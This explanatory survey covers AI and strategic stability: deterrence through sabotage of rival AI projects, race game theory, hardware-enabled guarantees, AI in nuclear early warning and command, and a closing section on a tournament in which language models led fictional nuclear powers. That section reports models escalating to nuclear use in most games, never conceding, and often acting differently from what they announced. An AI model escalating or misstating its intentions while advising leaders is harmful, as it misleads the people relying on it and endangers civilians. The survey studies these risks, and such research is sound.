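MAIM also requires AI to advance slowly enough for a rival to respond, but fast enough to threaten a decisive lead. David Abecassis argues that recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks, which would leave a rival too little time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney notes that if progress is slow, a rival that can keep up or steal the latest model never faces a decisive lead and has no reason to attack.

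A government could also try to protect its project by burying data centres or spreading a training run across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to be so slow and expensive that the government would lose much of its lead. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if a project can resist hacking and other sabotage, rivals can threaten it only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to want AI companies' computer security to stay imperfect, and Delaney lists keeping it imperfect among the policies that follow from MAIM. The same weaknesses would help criminals and terrorists steal powerful models, which *Superintelligence Strategy* is also meant to prevent.

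Poor intelligence could lead a state to attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race rather than to MAIM, because frightened states would consider attacking even without a doctrine. They think inspections and agreed warnings would make mistakes less likely. That is reasonable if governments adopt these measures along with the threats. But threats are much easier to adopt than inspections, and adopting them alone would make false alarms more dangerous.

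Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND ask why the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would reveal its intentions. These effects would slow a determined state more than stop it. Deterring it would require a punishment worse than losing the project, and a more severe punishment would carry a greater risk of nuclear war.

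Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of escalation would be worse without MAIM. They say a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' systems. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but neither went ahead. This record gives little reason to expect a preventive strike against a large nuclear power.

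Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, the estimate is a 60 per cent chance that it would act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did act, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. The estimates are one person's judgements, and they depend on one another, because China is less likely to act if it expects Washington to fight back. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more sceptical and treats MAIM as a leading example of hype about AI and deterrence.

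### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In 2024 a US congressional advisory commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In reply, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind a race to build it. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper argues that, if both assumptions hold, an American project would threaten the survival of China and Russia, which might then risk a limited attack to stop it.

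Washington could avoid a preventive attack only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals don't grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and Washington would not need to beat them. The second is that Washington hides the project, which is unlikely given the data centres, electricity and people it would need. The third is that China believes it could win, but a race that close would leave the United States no spare time for safety. If China can steal the research, the United States also gains no lead, yet preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

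Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. The developer might lose control of a system able to defeat the world's armies, or the handful of people in charge of it might gain enough power to end democracy at home. They conclude that winning alone is worth much less than it seems, and illustrate this with a game. If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

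Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better if *p* is more than one in nine. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing while the rival holds back. If that value were 9, a state would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever its rival did. Anyone who thinks the winner could control superintelligence, and use it wisely, will set this value high.

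The argument works best against people who want a race because they think superintelligence would be decisive. Many officials want only a general lead in technology, which *The Manhattan Trap* allows for, but China might not be able to tell the two aims apart. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. However, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading AI companies, which also sell ordinary products, are planning for AI that does AI research.

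### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Here "preemption" means putting AGI into use before the rival does, not attacking the rival. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike costs *I* to carry out. With probability *s* it disarms the enemy and wins a prize *V*, and otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. Waiting preserves the peace, which counts as zero. The strike is worthwhile only if *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I* is above zero, so the smallest prize that would justify it is

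*V** = (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*) / *s*

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must be worth 910 if the strike has a 10% chance of success, and about 12 if it has a 90% chance. The required prize rises with the damage from retaliation and falls as the chance of success increases. This is why the threat of retaliation can deter a strike, and why better tracking of missiles would matter.

In the AI race, *s* is the chance that the first AGI is safe, and *D* is the damage to everyone if it is not. The state that deploys first has the same expected result as before. But a state that waits no longer gets zero, because its rival deploys instead and the catastrophe can still happen. The waiting state's expected result is −(1 − *s*)*D*. That term now appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so deploying first is better whenever

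*V* > *I* / *s*

If the chance of safety is one in ten, deploying first is better than waiting once the prize is worth more than 10. With a prize worth 100, for example, deploying first has an expected value of 10 − 90 − 1 = −81, while waiting is worth −90. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prize values from 10 to 910, where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Doubling *D*, the size of the possible disaster, nearly doubles the top of that range but leaves the bottom unchanged, so a larger one does nothing to slow the race.

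This result depends on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy if the first state waits. If the rival might hold back, part of *D* returns to the calculation. The last column of the table extends Tan's model to a rival with an even chance of holding back.

| Chance of success (*s*) | Smallest prize for a nuclear strike | Smallest prize for deploying AGI first, if the rival is certain to deploy | The same, if the rival has an even chance of holding back |
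| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 | 460 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 | 52 |
| 0.9 | about 12 | about 1.1 | about 6.7 |

At *s* = 0.1, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival holds back raises the smallest prize from 10 to 100. So the brake is weaker than in a nuclear standoff, but it disappears only if each side is sure the other won't hold back. Tan notes that cooperation is stable in a separate RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. That model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's covers a race already under way. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

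Another weakness is that Tan's model compares leading and following at the same chance of safe AGI, even though that chance rises in the model with the length of safety research. If waiting meant that the rival deployed later, at *s* = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the waiting state's expected loss would fall from 90 to 50, and the smallest prize that would make going first worthwhile would rise from 10 to 410. The model also leaves out sabotage and negotiation, so a state that doesn't deploy has no way to influence its rival.

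Some other changes to Tan's assumptions would increase the pressure to deploy. One is to count domination as a loss. Tan describes the loser as completely dominated, yet gives it a payoff of zero if the winner's AGI is safe. Another, which Tan does analyse, is to assume that states distrust their rival's safety standards. A state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has more reason to hurry as the possible disaster grows.

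### Reassuring a rival

Tan suggests that the winner could share the prize. With the numbers used above, the winner would have to promise the loser between 47 and 50 per cent to align the race with the interests of both. This raises the commitment problem, since a state with complete dominance could keep everything. Tan also proposes a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. This would require an authority that both Washington and Beijing would obey.

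Special hardware might make some promises enforceable. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a small security processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. It could also block computations that broke the rules. If the processor only provided proof, a state could abandon the agreement at any time. But if changing the rules required signatures from several countries, a state that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new, unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react.

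Two kinds of promise could be built on this:

- A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any country from getting too far ahead. It might cap the size of models, require countries to share them, or let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie describe this mutual veto as a less explosive form of MAIM.
- A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep its advantage but bar it from threatening other states, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. It might ban advanced missile defences, for instance.

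A leading state would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee, but a lagging one should be wary of it, because the most dangerous technologies may be ones nobody has thought of yet, and by the time they appear the lagging state will be in a weaker position to object. Washington, which is building the Golden Dome missile defence system, might find even the sovereignty guarantee hard to accept. The veto would create a new reason to act first in a crisis if armed forces came to depend on the chips, because each side could disable part of the other's military.

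Neither country would trust chips that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one made by each bloc, and shutting the chip down if their outputs disagree. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart at random. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. If only one device were sabotaged, they would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, and that one device might be enough to steal a powerful model, so the scheme needs other safeguards. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative.

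Tan expects good monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint near the end, when the side that is behind can see that it is about to lose. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, focus mainly on resilience. They want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A practical advantage over the other proposals is that Washington could start without China's agreement. If the strategy worked, a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening and there would be less reason to prevent it by force.

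### Has any government made the threat?

No government is known to have adopted MAIM or publicly threatened to attack a rival's AI programme. The nearest thing in 2026 was *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Jacob Stokes considers what the United States should do if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first. The options include military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before the system is finished. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records concern about escalation and notes that no incident has occurred. The CNAS report is not US policy, but Chinese planners may read it as a sign of what Washington is considering.

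On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third commercial site in Bahrain was also hit, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). The strikes show that cheap weapons can reach data centres and that at least one government is willing to use them for this. But the strikes were part of Iran's conflict with the United States, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building AGI. The targets were also in countries without nuclear weapons.

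The clearest evidence of a real threat would be an official statement that a particular kind of AI research abroad would lead to sabotage or attack. A leaked war plan, a military exercise aimed at a rival's training centres, or a peacetime attack that destroyed a training run without stealing anything would also count. Spying on AI companies would not be enough, because governments would do that anyway for commercial and military reasons. American limits on chip sales come closer, since they aim to slow China down, but they do so without force. Plans for sabotage would be secret, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak reason to think that none exist. The two governments' public agreement in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents also points against such plans.

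## AI in early warning and nuclear command

A government that fears a surprise attack relies on satellites and radar to detect one. If the attack could destroy its missiles on the ground, it may plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States keeps this option and that outside analysts often say Russia does too. AI could give leaders more time to decide whether to launch, but it could also falsely warn them of an attack.

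### From a satellite to a president

The table gives a timeline for a land-based missile's thirty-minute flight from Russia to the United States. The times are approximate because they vary with the launch site and governments keep the real ones secret.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What AI could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engines | Very little |
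| 1–4 | Officers check whether the signal is real | Faster sorting of missiles from fires, sunlight and space launches |
| 4–10 | Commanders confer and reach the president | Faster summaries of the evidence |
| 10–15 | Ground radar sees the missile above the horizon | Better tracking once the missile is in view |
| 15–23 | The president hears the options and decides | Ready-made options and forecasts of the enemy's response |
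| 23–28 | Crews authenticate the order and launch | Faster retargeting |
| 30 | The warhead lands | |

Automation already does some of this work. Horowitz and colleagues mention rapid retargeting, and rockets that transmit launch codes to missile silos.

On this timetable the president joins at about minute 10 and must decide by about minute 23, which leaves thirteen minutes, only eight of them after radar has confirmed the attack. If AI saved five minutes before the president joined, the total would rise to eighteen. The time after confirmation would still be eight minutes, because radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, and software can't change when that happens. The president could use the extra minutes to consult advisers or telephone Moscow, but wouldn't get better evidence.

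Other attacks leave much less time. A missile from a submarine near the coast might land in ten to fifteen minutes. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, including at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But faster software would not have settled the question, since radar can't show what a missile is carrying.

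When one state's weapons get faster, its rival comes under pressure to automate. If one state fields a weapon that arrives five minutes sooner, the other may automate its warning system to win those minutes back. The first state would then face an enemy that can respond faster, so it may automate too. Neither would have more time to think than it had at the start, and both would depend more on software. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing warned that this kind of arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI.

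There is some evidence that China feels pressure to respond faster to a nuclear attack, but little that this pressure has led it to use AI. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before the enemy's weapons landed. American officials see China's new silos as another sign that it is moving towards launch on warning. Su and colleagues report that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts.

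### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a satellite system checks for an attack once a minute and wrongly reports one only once in a million checks. It makes 525,600 checks a year, so it will raise a false alarm about every two years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 per cent a year, and that the system would detect 99 per cent of real attacks. The chance that any given alarm is real is

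*ad* / (*ad* + *nf*)

where *a* is the chance of an attack during the period, *d* the chance of detecting it, *n* the number of checks and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here that gives 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.5256), or about 2 per cent. Some changes to the example make a large difference:

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- |
| Satellites alone | 2% |
| AI makes the satellites' false alarms ten times rarer | 16% |
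| Radar must confirm, and wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 95% |
| Radar must confirm, but wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 10 | 16% |
| Satellites alone, on a day when the chance of attack is 1% | 87% |

Adding a second sensor helps far more than making the first one ten times better, provided that the two rarely make the same mistake. AI could weaken this protection against error if the same software interpreted both the satellite and radar data, or if engineers trained two programs on the same flawed simulations. They would have to use simulations because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack.

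The last row shows why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. Leaders then have more reason to believe a satellite warning, even though the satellites are no more accurate than before. If they have overestimated the danger, they will also overestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

Making a warning system less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it might miss a stealthy attack. Su and colleagues suggest that fear of missing one could speed up automation.

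### What the Soviet Union automated

Soviet intelligence built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. A US presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that Soviet officials had fed the program selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness, which biased its estimates the same way (summarised in *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). This contributed to a war scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A more sophisticated modern program would have had the same problem if given the same data.

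A few weeks earlier, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported five incoming American missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds registered as the heat of missile engines. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles. He judged the warning a computer error and did not pass it on as an attack.

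Oko's failure is good evidence that automated warning can go wrong and that a person can catch the mistake. It doesn't prove that the world was minutes from war, because Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch, and their radars would have found nothing. But another officer might have trusted the computer and reported the false alarm to leaders who already feared an American attack.

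The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system for retaliating if its leaders were dead. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

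Dead Hand was only semi-automatic, and it activated only after detecting explosions, so a false satellite alarm would not have set it off. It may even have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it had less reason to fire before they were sure. But an accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications failure could have looked like an attack, leaving the decision to an officer who had no superior to ask.

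### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate system. In the example above, suppose that officers reject 99 per cent of the satellites' false alarms. They will pass on one about every 190 years. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but officers come to trust the system and reject only 80 per cent of them, they will pass on one about every 95 years, twice as often as before.

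Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests training could help, although a short course might do more harm than good. The participants were members of the public and did not face the pressure of a real warning centre.

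Military operators have made the same kind of mistake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Because the crew had very little time, it is hard to tell how much of the error came from misplaced trust and how much from haste. A nuclear warning would also involve both.

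### Should retaliation be automatic?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known case for an American system of automated nuclear retaliation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave too little time to respond. An enemy might destroy the command system before the president could order retaliation, and might attack because it expected to succeed. They argued that an automated response based on AI would remove the temptation to attack by making retaliation certain.

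The argument is right that retaliation is vulnerable because it depends on the order getting through. But a government can address that in other ways, such as making communications more robust or giving senior officers authority in advance, as US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances. Delegation is also dangerous, but an officer can at least notice when a situation makes no sense.

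Opponents also point to failures of automation elsewhere. Faulty flight-control software contributed to fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010, and although the market recovered, a nuclear strike could not be reversed.

Hackers are another danger, even to systems that are not connected to the internet. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet virus to damage Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, which had no such connection. In a series of war games with officers, officials and academics, many players who found a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system exploited it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. These were games, but they suggest that a vulnerable command system could tempt an enemy to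 strike.

### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine can make the threat more believable because the leader gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

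Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia. All participants first read a version in which Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then one with an explicit nuclear threat. In some versions of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to carry it out. In others, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. The participants were 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. The MPs read both kinds of explicit threat.

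The table shows what changed when Putin's explicit threat was automated rather than under Putin's control.

| | First public sample | MPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | up 12.3 percentage points | up 0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | up more than 13 points | up 1.6 points, not statistically significant |
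| Willingness to defy the threat | strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% | support for defying it fell by about 9 points |

In the second public sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to defy Putin.

The MPs, the most relevant group, were less willing to defy an automated threat even though they did not think it was more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

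The study probably overstates how well such a threat would work. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which a real government would find hard to prove. Making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without building an automated system, had a larger effect on the first public sample than automating it did. The share who thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO ignored the threat was 35 per cent with a vague warning and 56 per cent with an explicit threat.

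### What the three countries have built

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that the United States has published far more about AI and nuclear weapons than China has. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of closing the gap towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of the work remained. Saalman's examples of existing or possible uses include diagnosing faults in communications equipment, maintaining B-52 bombers, and designing and monitoring warheads.

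China is improving its early-warning satellites and radars, and in a November 2025 white paper it listed early warning, command and control, and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is building. A state-owned missile company has worked since 2015 on using deep learning to combine data from several radars. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic weapons. This research would be useful for nuclear warning, but Saalman doesn't show that China has connected it to its nuclear command system.

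Saalman's survey does not cover Russia, where the public evidence is thinner. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Dead Hand was still in service. Su and colleagues cite Western studies showing broad agreement among Russian experts on keeping people central to nuclear decisions, but their views are only indirect evidence of what the Russian military has installed.

AI in nuclear command is probably confined to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, as reported by The News International (2026). Such systems cannot start a war on their own, but monitoring is close to early warning, and output from a support system can still mislead a leader.

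The AI race has clearly influenced research, as Chinese technical papers study American military AI closely, both to counter it and to develop something similar. It is harder to show that the race has influenced what either country has installed. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, calling it a barrier to American leadership, but that order dealt with the misuse of AI to make weapons and did not address nuclear command. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* criticises the focus on winning the race because it leaves out nuclear command.

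### Promises of human control

Governments have repeatedly promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Their wording varies a good deal.

| Date | Who | What they promised or demanded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | 63 countries, in the Seoul blueprint | Human control and involvement in nuclear decisions |
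| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any with AI |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to the US Treasury Secretary | Human involvement in any military decision made with AI |

The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 repeated that year's promise to keep a human "in the loop". The Trump administration published no review in 2025 but has not withdrawn the promise, and Cotton restated it to the Senate.

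The Seoul blueprint came from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China and India did not. Support had weakened by the third summit, which met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its declaration, and that the United States and China both declined.

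China's promise to Biden was its first to mention nuclear weapons explicitly. In War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call it a valuable first step. In its November 2025 white paper, however, China returned to older wording about human control of "relevant weapon systems". Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position could change, but it may just be a more general statement of the same policy.

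*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution, goes further than Biden and Xi did because it covers the whole command system, not only the decision to fire. The Assembly also urged nuclear powers to publish policies explaining how they would keep control. It adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

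The United States and Russia had both opposed the draft in committee (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime", although they had supported a similar text a year earlier. That change fits the Trump administration's emphasis on winning the AI race, and is the clearest sign that the race has made Washington less willing to accept international rules on military AI. However, the objection was not specifically about nuclear command.

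Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in spring 2026, a group of countries called the Stockholm Initiative submitted a paper on the risks of emerging technologies, including threats to nuclear command. The conference did not settle what human control means. In September, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) said there were still no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding governments to account.

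Xi used broader language at the White House that month, urging that AI remain "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). China's account of the talks included an offer to work together against the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

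### What the promises leave open

The Biden-Xi promise covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so it would allow almost everything in the timetable above. A president who launched missiles because AI wrongly reported an attack, and who chose from a list of options written by AI, would still have made that decision. The promise might even allow Dead Hand, since an officer in a bunker made the final choice. The 2022 wording is stricter because it also covers the actions that inform a decision, but it doesn't specify how much a person must do. An officer with twenty seconds to approve a computer's warning is involved but has little control over the outcome.

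The boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons adds to the confusion. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control", because nobody supervises a guided missile all the way to its target. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so it isn't clear whether the nuclear or the conventional standard should apply to software that helps aim it.

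Even a precise promise would be as hard to verify as a limit on any other military AI. Watching an officer turn a key would not prove that the system had no automatic mode, and a government could install new software the day after the inspectors left. An enemy could also use what its inspectors learned to disable the command system. Russia has cited the difficulty of verification as a reason not to make the promise.

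The promises may still be useful. They give officials a reason to reject a proposal for an automatic launch system, and they make it more embarrassing for a government to announce one. But governments give up little by making them, because few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. A rival also learns little from them about the more likely problem, a human decision based on bad advice from a machine.

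Kimball suggests regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical talks on "firebreaks" that would stop automated actions from leading to escalation. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would help even if a rival was dishonest about its software. If a state stored its warheads away from its missiles, for example, crews would need hours to reattach them, and a false alarm would be over long before they could launch.

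## AI advice in simulated nuclear crises

A president who alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons may still rely on AI for much of what comes before the decision. Staff could ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, what an enemy troop movement means, how to respond, and how to word a warning. The answers would shape what the president says and does, and the enemy would react. None of this would break the promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts brought together by RAND were already worried that a commander might launch a strike on the advice of an AI assistant working from wrong information. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could amplify leaders' psychological blind spots, give them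 more information than they can absorb, and speed up escalation.

Even a modest tendency in AI models to recommend nuclear threats could matter over a whole crisis. Suppose, hypothetically, that human advisers recommend a threat at 5 per cent of decisions and an AI model recommends one at 20 per cent. If the leader follows the AI half the time and the humans otherwise, the chance of a threat at each decision is 12.5 per cent. Over ten decisions, the chance of at least one threat rises from 40 per cent with human advice alone to 74 per cent. Researchers have measured rates of about 20 per cent in some models, but nobody knows how often a leader would take the advice.

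### Payne's tournament

The best-known test is a tournament described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers against one another. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army.

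On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models picked from thirty options that they saw only as descriptions. Payne scored these on a hidden scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). The scale adapts the "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. This invented exchange uses Payne's options and scores:

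| Turn | State A announces | State A does | State B announces | State B does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Large exercises (40) | Large exercises (40) | Limited sanctions (20) | Border incursions (50) |
| 2 | Nuclear weapons "under consideration" (125) | The same (125) | Ground advances (70) | Moves tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) |
| 3 | Threat against B's forces (350) | One nuclear strike on a military target (450) | Threat against A's forces (350) | The same (350) |
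| 4 | Return to pre-crisis positions (0) | The same (0) | Threat to destroy cities (850) | The same (850) |

Payne treats an announcement as matching the action if the two are within 50 points of each other. State B's action therefore matches its announcement on turn 1, but on turn 2 State B goes 105 points beyond what it announced. State A goes 100 points beyond what it announced on turn 3.

Each turn, territory moves towards the side with the higher score, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins outright. B gains a little on turns 1 and 2, and A gains on turn 3. A's withdrawal on turn 4 is the most peaceful move in the exchange, but it loses by far the most territory because the gap is 850 points. A's earlier nuclear strike widened that gap, since a threat against cities counts as only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon. If A had answered with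 the same threat, it would have lost no territory.

In 95 per cent of the real games at least one side reached 450, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 76 per cent at least one side reached 850.

| Model | Games in which it reached 450 | Games in which it reached 850 | Announcements that matched the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 50% |
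| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 75% |

Eight of the thirty options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The closest any came to conceding was returning to its starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. Nuclear moves rarely made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after a quarter of the moves at or above 125, and after 14 or 18 per cent of those at or above 450 (Payne gives both figures).

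How closely the models' actions matched their announcements varied with the stakes. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels, but once its moves passed 200 on the scale it usually did more. GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it had announced. In one game it threatened a nuclear attack but carried out only a conventional one. Gemini, which had identified the pattern of empty threats, predicted a conventional offensive on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes. If a government let such a model draft its warnings, its adversary could learn to ignore them.

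### What the 95 per cent figure measures

The 95 per cent figure, which made headlines, overstates how ready the models were to use nuclear weapons. Payne counts every option scoring 450 or more as tactical use, including threats to destroy cities, which score 850 and 950. Models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so some of the games in the 95 per cent may have involved no nuclear explosion. The figure also counts games rather than decisions. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at or above 450 in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

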